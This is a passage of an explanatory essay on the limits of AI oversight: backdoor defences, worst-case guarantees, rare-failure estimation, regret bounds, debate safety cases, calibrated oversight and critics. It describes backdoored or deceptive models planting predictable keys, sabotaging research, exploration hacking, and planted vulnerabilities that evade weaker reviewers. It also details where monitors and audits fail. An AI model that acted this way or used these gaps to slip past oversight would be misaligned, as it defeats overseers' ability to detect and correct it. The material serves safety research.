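- A model can fairly easily learn never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
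- If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

The first condition excludes descriptions such as "a request that makes the model plant a secret", because every model fails on that by definition. The essay suggests dealing with these by weighting each description α by how likely it is to come true in use:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

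If there is a 1% chance that a request containing the factors will reach the company's model this year, and the model would certainly plant a secret in response, the product of the two probabilities is 0.01. For "a request that makes the model plant a secret", the second probability is always 1, but the first is close to zero if the model is safe.

The hard part is estimating the second factor for a request that nobody can write. The overseer would have to look inside the model for whatever checks for the factors. Christiano gives a reason to think this is possible for malign failures. Training makes a part of the model capable only if that part does something during training. A malign failure draws on the model's abilities, so the parts responsible should already be active on training data, even though they behave well under the conditions there. He admits this argument is subtle and easy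 to get wrong.

The overseer in this scheme is an amplified copy of the model, so it may share the defect. The essay proposes having an older, trusted version do the checking. If that version finds unacceptable behaviour, it searches the versions saved between itself and the current model for the point where the behaviour began, and developers retrain from just before that point. If the defect persists once it appears, halving the range with each check locates its start among 1,000 saved versions in ten checks.

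All this makes bad situations easier to reach in a search, but the overseer still has to recognise bad behaviour.

### Passing on a guarantee by proof

Formal verification can cover every input at once, but it needs a precise rule to check, and nobody can write "no harmful behaviour" as such a rule. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model as the rule:

1. The company starts with a model S that is too slow for daily use but that it trusts to say whether any output is acceptable.
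2. It trains a fast model F to do the work.
3. A verifier proves that S would accept F's output on every input in some range.

The company could then build the next, stronger S from many copies of F and repeat the process. A valid proof leaves no chance of error for the property it covers, so small risks would no longer build up over rounds of the loop. The loop can't produce the first trusted model, so Christiano suggests starting with a narrow range of questions, a weaker model or a simple set of explicit reasoning rules.

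A verifier can't try every input, so it analyzes a simplified version of the system. Suppose a program computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the two terms as independent has to allow for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, so it can prove only that the result lies between −1 and 1. That shows that the result never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.5. Christiano describes this kind of simplification as giving the adversary extra moves that are impossible in reality. If the adversary can't cause a failure even with those moves, no real input can cause one.

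One participant in the discussion of this proposal objected that a worst-case proof would require running S many more times than training does, and each run takes substantial resources. Christiano replied that the overhead may be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the work uses nearly all of the model's capacity. That may be true of some properties, but the proof relies on S's judgment, so F may still write predictable keys if S accepts them.

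### Correcting a program without finding its errors

In arithmetic there is a way to remove errors without detecting them. Suppose the company buys a program P that should return f(x), the last two digits of 7x, for any x from 0 to 99. The seller has tampered with P so that it returns 0 instead of 91 when x is 13.

The company doesn't look for the tampering. To find f(x), it picks a random number r from 0 to 99 and computes

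$$P(x+r)-P(r)$$

keeping only the last two digits at each step. This works because f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). With x = 13 and r = 50, P returns 41 for 63 and 50 for 50. The difference is −9, which becomes 91 when the count wraps around at 100.

The method fails only if P gives a wrong answer to one of the two queries. Since r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is x + r after wrapping around. If P is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs, each query therefore hits an error with probability δ, and

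$$\Pr_r\big[P(x+r)-P(r)\ne f(x)\big]\le 2\delta$$

The bound holds for every x, including one the seller chose to cause trouble. Here δ is 1%, and for x = 13 exactly two values of r, 0 and 13, give a wrong answer, so an input that used to fail every time now fails 2% of the time. If the company repeats the calculation eleven times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in 100 million.

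The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply, because the company treats P the same way whether it is sound or corrupt, and so never needs to decide which it is. The company can check an average-case guarantee by testing P on random inputs with known answers, and the method turns that guarantee into a worst-case one.

But the company has to know that the right answers follow a linear rule. P must also answer each query without access to the other. A program with no memory always does this, but an AI that saw both x + r and r could subtract r to recover x and give wrong answers whenever x was 13.

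### Washing a learned model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this idea to models that learn from data in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare the defense to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. In their main example, a tax agency buys a model that detects fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The seller has hidden a backdoor in the model and charges tax evaders for small changes, such as writing their address differently, that make it pass their returns.

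Goldwasser and colleagues count the cleaning as successful if the cleaned model is accurate on average and behaves almost exactly like a model from a source that the agency chose without reference to the seller's model. The seller's secret choices then make no meaningful difference, though the cleaned model can still be wrong about some returns. The seller's model must be accurate on average, which the agency can easily test, but they make no security assumption about it. They do assume that the true answers follow a certain kind of pattern, which the seller can't control.

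One pattern is a linear relationship between numerical inputs and the answer. The subtraction trick fails here because real quantities don't wrap around. If an input must lie between 0 and 1 and x is 0.9, then adding a random r from the same range gives a point outside it nine times in ten, and the model may be useless there. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. The model's answers at those two points determine a line, which gives an estimate at x, and the final answer is the median of many such estimates.

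This needs no new data and only a modest number of queries, but it magnifies errors. With many inputs, random points usually lie far from x, so a slight error at each can become a large one at x. For an answer within δ of the truth, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most points, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the model has to be 20,000 times as precise as the answer the company wants.

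The magnification is much larger for curved relationships. If the right answers follow a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, it is on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, or roughly 7 × 10¹¹ before constant factors when n = 1,000 and d = 3. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of about this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

For yes-or-no inputs, the company can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. The method assumes that the true answer is a weighted sum of simple patterns, where every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The company uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from its own data. If τ is 0.3 and the suspect model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, none of that model's weights can be off by more than 0.1. Patterns that matter then keep a weight of at least 0.2 in size and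 the rest stay at or below 0.1, so no backdoor can make the company confuse them. The method covers shallow decision trees, among other simple models.

All three methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed range, which is rarely true of real data. They also assume that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for others. If the company had tossed a coin to decide whether to block each account number, a model's correct answers about a million accounts would be no help in working out the answer for the next account. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in such cases cleaning a model takes no less work than training a new one.

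A company might try to approximate the method for a language model by rewording each request several ways and taking the majority answer. This resembles randomised smoothing, an established defence in which a model answers many slightly altered copies of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that smoothing fails against a deliberate backdoor because an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to all inputs similar to the original. For example, if a model writes predictable keys whenever a request mentions a certain brand of chip, rewording the rest of the request would not prevent it.

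Nobody has shown that writing safe code has a structure like that of the linear examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and say further work should look for broader patterns in real data, or use the model's internals. For now, the nearest thing the company has is its rule of replacing the model's fixed number with one the company draws itself.

### Spotting the trigger when it arrives

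Researchers at ARC took a different approach to backdoors. Since nobody may be able to tell whether a model contains one, their defender asks only whether a particular input would set it off, which is enough to block that input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function f that gives yes-or-no answers, and a distribution of inputs.
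2. A random draw from that distribution chooses the trigger x*.
3. The attacker builds a second function f*, which gives a different answer from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look alike.

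With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs whose answers a class of functions can set in every possible combination. The defender trains several new models on random samples of the suspect function's answers and lets them vote on the input. Most samples won't include an input where f and f* disagree, so most of the new models learn the ordinary behaviour. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in 10 million, the proof puts the chance of a mistake at about 0.15%.

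Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, generally at least about equal to their number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the theorem would usefully protect only against backdoors that affect much less than one input in a trillion. The defender's method also takes exponential time.

Faster defences exist for some simple classes of function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and a random input follows a given path of k questions with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If a tree has at most 1,000 paths, a random input follows one with 30 or more questions less than once in a million times. If a backdoor changes the tree's output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, its trigger must follow a path that long in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random trigger is very unlikely to do so in the original. So the defender only has to reject inputs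 that follow long paths, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it looks at how a function reaches its answer. The approach doesn't carry over easily to other systems. For example, the paper includes a logical formula in which a backdoor never gives any step an unusual combination of inputs, so a checker looking for such combinations would miss it.

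General programs are harder to defend. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can make a program give the wrong answer on one input and scramble its code so thoroughly that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than chance. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, but they consider a less formal kind much more plausible.

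They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and stops when it notices that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because the trigger in their game is chosen at random, and nothing forces such a model to choose its trigger that way. They are also wary of defences that retrain a copy of the model, since a similar training process could have produced the deception. But a developer who watches all of training has information that the defender in the game lacks. For example, in their impossibility proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger.

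### Good results for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection would apply a similar idea to neural networks. Suppose the output of the company's key generators always looks random. In the cases the company treats as normal, it looks random because the model chose each generator's fixed number at random, but in a new case it looks random because the model worked backwards from a secret and designed the number to look random. A detector would learn the normal reason and raise an alarm whenever the output looked random for a different one.

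If it worked, this would overcome the engineers' blind spot, because the detector needs neither an example nor a definition of a predictable key. But the normal cases must be mostly sound. If the model often planted secrets in those cases too, the detector would classify planted secrets as normal.

The method also assumes that some efficient procedure can tell the two reasons apart, which is far from certain. ARC's essay on distinguishing mechanisms explains that if no such procedure exists, training can't produce an honest reporter of what a model knows either, because there is no such reporter to find. One fallback is to make cameras and other sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier than fooling them. The essay's author finds relying on this frightening, since the most capable AIs would all gain from tampering and only the strength of the defences would stop them.

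Anomaly detection is no longer ARC's main project. An ARC researcher writes in the organisation's latest account of its research that nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly deprioritised the work.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

ARC now focuses on calculating how often a model would do something terrible, even if it has never done so in a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why running more tests isn't enough. With n samples, a tester can estimate a probability well if it is larger than about 1/n. If the probability is far smaller, the tester will almost always see no failures, whether it is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

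The audit formula bounds the failure rate after a clean record, but the company may also want to know how likely a failure is in its next batch of work. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After m clean tasks, with a check that never misses, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After 30,000 clean tasks, that is a 25% chance of a failure in the next 10,000. Bringing it down to 1% would take about 990,000 clean tasks.

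The 2024 paper studies a small version of the problem: how likely a language model is, on random inputs, to pick one particular word fragment as its next output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of inputs give the fragment a fairly high score, a tenth of those give it a higher score, and so on for nine levels, then the probability of reaching the last level is

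$$0.1^9=10^{-9}$$

With 1,000 samples at each level, this takes about 9,000 samples, while plain sampling would take about a billion for the event to occur once on average. The paper also introduces a way of scoring such estimates that rewards honest ones, because an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger and one that is too high can waste the auditors' time.

The method depends on a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to the failure. The score may not rise this way for a model that plants a secret only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because a request with one wrong digit could be as harmless as any other. Both papers also study an event that a computer can check exactly, but the company doesn't know how to check whether the model wrote a predictable key.

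### Estimating without trusting samples

ARC is currently trying to avoid sampling the model's behaviour altogether. An ARC researcher describes a "mechanistic" estimate as one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He admits that ARC has no exact definition, but illustrates the idea by asking whether more of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors.

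Say someone checks 1,000 of the 2³⁰ numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, an excess of 40. A pollster would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate an excess of 4% among all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator assumes by default that even and odd numbers balance out and that checking one number gives no information about the others. It therefore expects no excess among the unchecked numbers and divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.000004%. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could find and give to the estimator as advice.

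This way of treating evidence makes sense when the model under study might be deceptive. Someone who generalizes from a sample will expect a model that has behaved well 1,000 times to keep doing so, and a malign model can exploit that expectation.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (simple networks in which each layer feeds the next) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The estimator tracks the mean, spread and finer statistics of the signals from layer to layer, and calculates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

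Training shapes a frontier model's weights in many ways. ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as advice. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

This plan could in principle address the company's blind spot. If the model learned during training how to build a predictable key, the estimator would learn it at the same time, even if no engineer ever did. ARC's researcher thinks it would be infeasible, for cryptographic reasons, to extract from its finished weights all the information a model has learned, but that watching training is likely to make this possible.

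Several parts are missing. He says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The estimator also has to handle real requests, which don't follow a bell curve. ARC is willing to learn about these from samples, since they weren't produced to fool anyone, but it has spent little time on the details.

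ARC also wants the estimator to stay accurate when developers train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimator overlooks one kind of failure, this training will favour that kind, just as training on reviewers' verdicts favours the flaws they miss. This is a much stronger requirement than beating sampling on random networks.

Finally, someone has to define what the estimator should count, using a mathematical function, however slow to compute, that scores outputs or states of the world. ARC's researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Even if an estimator had information about a secret in a key generator and what the secret would allow, the company would still need a definition of harm that included it.

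## What can be guaranteed when single failures are tolerable?

The payments company doesn't need to define catastrophe for work in which no single mistake does much damage, such as moving a button or formatting a report. It can let the model make mistakes on these tasks, then correct them and retrain the model.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems in this setting must therefore be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources before retraining corrects them.

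Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, including all its later effects. Let k be the number of decisions the model makes before training can take account of any one of them. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is to fall short of an aligned model by at most an amount on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bad change costs at most $1,000 and the company retrains after every 30 tasks. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is $3 million over 10,000 tasks, or $300 per task, and it falls to $30 per task over a million tasks. But if one bad change could cost $500 million, the bound for 10,000 tasks would be $150 million per task, which is too high to be useful.

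Online training could be enough here because the company trains on tasks that actually arise, so testers don't have to anticipate them. Christiano shows that the total shortfall is a sum of shortfalls on single decisions:

$$\sum_t \big(U_t(y_t^{*})-U_t(y_t)\big)$$

Here U_t(y) is the expected value of the outcome if the model gives output y at step t and behaves well from then on, y_t is its actual output, and y_t* is what an aligned model would have given. A company that could calculate U_t would only need to train the model to do well on each decision. In practice, the value of a decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. Christiano therefore requires only that the model do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

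### How a regret bound works

Learning theory has an exact bound for a simpler problem. A learner chooses among N strategies over T rounds. Each round, it picks one at random, with probability proportional to the strategy's weight. All weights start at 1. The learner then sees how much every strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), so strategies that do badly relative to the others become less likely to be picked.

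If the best strategy's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*). A standard inequality shows that the final weights of all the strategies add up to at most N·e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), where L is the learner's expected total loss. The best strategy's weight can't exceed the sum of all the weights, so

$$L-L^{*}\le \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{T\eta}{8}$$

The left side is the learner's regret. The best choice of η makes the average regret per round at most

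$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

This theorem comes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it with a version for larger losses.

Suppose a strategy consists of 100 yes-or-no choices about how to write code, so N is 2¹⁰⁰. Over a million tasks, the average regret is at most about 0.6%, even if the mix of tasks changes completely. Over 10,000 tasks, the bound is 5.9%.

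No computer could store 2¹⁰⁰ separate weights, so developers train a neural network by adjusting it in small steps. That method has a similar bound only when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold compared with the best model that training could find. He says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but he doesn't have a proof.

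Even the exact theorem allows disasters. An average regret of 0.6% over a million tasks allows about 5,900 more failures than the best strategy would have, and a disaster counts as only one of them. If a predictable key counted as 10,000 ordinary bugs, the bound would be 10,000 times as large, and it would take 100 trillion tasks to bring the average regret back down to 0.6% of an ordinary bug.

### When nobody sees the loss

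The learner in the theorem sees every strategy's loss after each round, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out. But the company sees results only for the code its model wrote, and it learns of a failure only if somebody notices it.

Partial monitoring is the study of learners whose signals may not reveal their losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) proves that problems with finitely many actions and signals fall into four classes. The table gives the best learner's worst-case regret in each class, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

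| What the learner can find out | Growth of total regret | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| It needs no information, because one action is always best | None | 0 |
| It can compare competing actions by trying them or close alternatives | √T | 1,000 |
| It can compare them only by also trying other, possibly costly, actions | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Its signals can't settle which action is better | T | 1,000,000 |

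*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls the last class "hopeless" and gives the example of two actions with the same feedback. The company faces such a problem if it must choose between two key generators that always pass review, one of which produces predictable keys. Over 10,000 choices, any rule will pick the unsafe generator at least 5,000 times on average either when the first generator is the unsafe one or when the second is.

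The company doesn't have to audit everything, though. If it audits a random fraction x of tasks and the learner updates only on those, the bound on average regret becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2xT}}$$

Auditing 1% of a million tasks gives a bound of 5.9% on average regret, the same as auditing all of 10,000 tasks. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves that no method can avoid this dependence on the number of audits in the worst case. With 10,000 audits and 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, every method has an average regret of at least about 1.6% on some sequences of losses.

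Typical sequences may be much easier. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations of a learner that looked up only some of the outcomes. With 225 strategies and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that looked up all of them.

But an audit must reveal the loss. If auditors catch a random half of all failures, the company can double the recorded losses to correct for the misses. If they never recognise predictable keys, the recorded loss from such keys is zero, so no correction is possible and the bound does not cover them.

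### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate and online training. They imagine an AI company that uses its own model for AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. They worry mainly that this second copy will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

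According to one argument, debate training could limit the share of wrong answers and actions to a small ε, continued training could keep it there, and errors this rare couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome. The argument rests on five premises.

The **good human input** premise requires judges to detect failures, at least after debate has reduced them to simple questions. People, or a model that simulates them, judge the final step of each debate. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. The company could measure judges' errors on questions with known answers, though the results may not hold for other questions. Buhl and colleagues expect this premise to be among the hardest to establish.

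**A debate protocol without obfuscated arguments.** The protocol has to bring hidden flaws to the judges' attention. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, but they offer no evidence that arguments in AI research are stable enough for it. Instability would only leave the company with fewer answers, but another gap affects safety. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise a debater for using one term in two senses, so that each subclaim looks true on its own but the conclusion is false.

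**An exploration guarantee.** Suppose a debater can expose a predictable key but never tries, so training never rewards it for doing so. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward it could earn. The company could use this evidence in place of detecting deception, so it wouldn't have to define or find scheming. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

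Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to get a robust exploration guarantee when they wrote the paper, and they called this a major gap. Such a guarantee would also be only as good as the reward. If judges see no danger in a fixed number, a debater could satisfy the guarantee without mentioning it, because it would lose no reward by keeping quiet.

**Continued online training.** Debates evaluate every answer and action during use, and the company retrains the model regularly. The finished paper must also pass a series of separate debates. Retraining would stand in for detecting in advance the new situations in which the model might start to behave badly. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument straightforward, though the company would still have to show that it retrains often enough. But retraining can't correct errors that debate misses. If a fraction ε′ of outputs remains wrong after debate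 training, the bound is on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T$$

As T grows, the first term's contribution per task shrinks towards zero, but the second's stays at ρε′. If ε′ is 0.1%, ρε′ is $1 per task when an error can cost at most $1,000, and $500,000 per task when an error can cost up to $500 million.

To argue that a context is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, as if an extremely capable adversary had chosen it. They then need to show that successful sabotage would take at least some number Z of bad actions, and that the model can't take that many in one run. Showing this would replace the need to detect the remaining errors.

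Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The model then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. But the average would be the same if one run in ten contained exactly ten bad actions and the rest contained none, and sabotage could then succeed in a tenth of the runs. An average error rate is therefore not enough for the case, which needs either a limit that holds in every run or evidence about how errors cluster.

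Nobody has proved any of the five premises for a real system. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They add that continued training could make the model capable of sabotage in fewer steps, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model.

### Holding observed failures to a target

Calibrated Collective Oversight is a way to hold the failure rate of a finished model to a chosen target without retraining it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a safe fallback action a₀ is always available, such as leaving the code alone. The main model proposes several actions and gives each a score U(a) for usefulness. Weaker overseers also score each action, and the penalty Δ(a) adds up how far their scores for a differ from their scores for a₀. The system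 then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$$

A larger λ makes it more cautious. After each step the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

If the target failure rate α is 10% and η is 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.27 and a success lowers it by 0.03, so λ has no net change when one step in ten fails.

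The theorem follows from adding up these changes. Let λ̄ be a level at which the system always chooses the fallback. Once λ reaches it, there are no more failures and λ starts to fall, so λ never rises above λ̄ + η. If it starts at λ₀, no higher than that limit, then after n steps

$$\text{average loss}\le \alpha+\frac{(\bar{\lambda}-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. But the proof requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If all of them gave a predictable key generator the same scores as the fallback, no value of λ would rule it out.

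Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches, each seeing only four other files from the project. They also tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where players face ethical choices.

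| | SWE-bench: vulnerable patches accepted | SWE-bench: problems solved | MACHIAVELLI: violations | MACHIAVELLI: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Both failure rates were close to the target. In a variant of the software test, the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80% and back. The method's failure rate stayed between 10.2% and 12.0%, while the rate for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold reached 15.5%.

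These results are weaker evidence that the overseers recognised vulnerabilities. The method adjusts λ using the true outcome, so it can hit the target even with poor overseers if it uses the fallback often enough. Suppose the company ignored the overseers, accepted the most thorough patch for a random 17.6% of problems and used the fallback for the rest. Based on the table, it would expect to accept vulnerable patches 9.7% of the time and solve 15.0% of the problems. The full method solved about one more problem out of 300 than this.

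In the software test, the experimenters knew the true outcomes because they knew which patches had secret instructions. In the game, another copy of the main model counted the violations. The payments company would have no list of planted flaws and no model it trusts to spot predictable keys.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that, in many real settings, true outcomes arrive rarely or come from a fallible judge. They work out what happens when observations are imperfect:

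- If each loss becomes known at most D steps late, the bound rises by D/n. A delay of 500 steps adds 5 percentage points after 10,000 steps, and the effect fades with time.
- If errors in the observed losses average zero and have typical size σ, then with probability 1 − δ the bound rises by at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). With σ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, that is 1.2 points after 10,000 steps.
- If the errors can be up to σ in size and needn't average zero, the bound rises by σ permanently.

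Missed failures bias the observed failure rate downward. The method holds the observed rate near a target α, so if reviewers catch each failure with probability d, the true rate can approach α/d. With a 10% target, the true rate can approach 20% when d is 0.5, and there is no useful limit when d is 0.1 or less. When d is zero, every failure looks like a success and lowers λ, so the system becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati also say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

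### Dividing dangerous work into small steps

A company can sometimes lower the stakes by redesigning the work. Suppose it has 100,000 customer accounts holding $5,000 each, and a thief with one master key could steal all $500 million. If the company gives every account its own key and one of those keys is predictable, a thief could use it to steal at most $5,000.

How much this helps depends on whether the keys fail together. If each key independently has a 0.1% chance of being predictable, about 100 accounts are at risk and the expected loss is $500,000. If the model instead makes all the keys from one fixed number, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has access to the secret behind that number, the expected loss is still $500,000, but there is a 0.1% chance of losing everything.

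A participant in the discussion of Christiano's programme objected to using AI for large tasks because splitting a task into many small decisions protects against a few independent errors, for instance through voting, but not against many decisions going wrong together. The participant argued that such correlated errors are more likely than independent ones if the AI's understanding of the world is wrong. Christiano accepted that developers can't separate the risk of catastrophe from the rest of the work.

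The objection is strongest when the model is malign, because it can choose errors that add up, or when copies of one model share a blind spot. The company can reduce the correlation by drawing a separate random number for each key itself. The company can't do this for every kind of error, because it has to know what the errors might have in common.

Harm can also build up without any single large error. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards make every big change happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He writes that the situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

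His bound depends on the delay k before retraining corrects an error, and that delay has no limit if the failure goes undetected. If the model writes 30 predictable keys before anyone notices, the company loses at most $150,000. If nobody notices until it has written all 100,000, the loss could reach $500 million, even though no single decision costs more than $5,000. So work is low-stakes only if people notice failures before the losses add up.

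If the company can't divide or reverse a step, it could check proposed actions before carrying them out. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions, and generating many of them to reduce the remaining error. They also hope people are less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones. That may be true of crashes and wrong payments, but the engineers always miss predictable keys, which are also a severe error.

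*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a stronger result for an agent that can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions from online learning, the agent's total regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent. So the agent needs help less and less often. But the payments company has no suitable mentor for key generators.

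## What do these limits mean for other oversight methods?

Most oversight methods that developers use today, or plan to use soon, lack theorems like those for debate and online training. At the payments company, AI critics could help the reviewers, a strong model could learn from a weaker one's labels, a monitor could read the model's written reasoning, auditors could search the model's internals, or AIs could take over the research into oversight. Each method helps with some of the reasons reviewers miss failures, but each also requires the company to assume something it can't confirm by counting the failures it catches.

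### Critics that help people judge other AIs

In recursive reward modelling, the AIs that help people judge the next model can be critics that look for faults in its work. Critics are well suited to failures that reviewers see but can't judge. For example, an engineer who has never heard of predictable keys could learn about them from a critic's warning.

The company has to assume that the critic recognises the flaw and mentions it. The engineers must also be able to tell a sound warning from a false alarm, because their verdicts train the critic too. They can easily confirm a warning that comes with an input that crashes the program, but not a warning that someone worked backwards to a fixed number. If they keep rejecting the second kind of warning, the critic will learn to leave it out.

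William Saunders, who proposed heavy penalties for failures that overseers rarely catch, later worked on critics at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), he and his colleagues found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But the models seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic to review code. When the code contained errors that a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it. These results don't measure how many errors both the people and the critic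 missed.

Two critics can easily miss the same fault. For *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) wrote test conversations about 40 kinds of personal data. Nothing in a conversation was supposed to reveal whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's details. Two leading language models checked the tests and approved all 40. But in 25 of the 28 cases where the correct and leaked values could be ordered, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could do better than guessing without understanding the conversation. A pattern this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 37,000 tries. Repairing the tests overturned three of Xu's findings.

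That single case doesn't give a detection rate. In Elasky and colleagues' broader experiment, a critic reduced approvals of wrong solutions only when it was better than the judge at recognising them. A series of critics, each helping to train the next, would also face the losses that Engels and colleagues estimated for each step of nested oversight.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation is an attempt to supervise AI without better judges. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it will outperform the weaker model, which represents people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. This hope is reasonable because the strong model may have already learned what makes a key generator sound during its general training, and may need the labels only to identify the task.

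This method also addresses failures that the overseer can't judge. It assumes that the student will learn what the labels were meant to measure rather than what the teacher would have said. ARC faced the same problem with its reporter, which could get a perfect score by predicting what humans would believe. If the teacher's errors are scattered, they are hard to imitate, and imitating them gains the student little. But if the teacher labels every predictable key as sound, the student can match the labels perfectly by also labeling those keys as sound.

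Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

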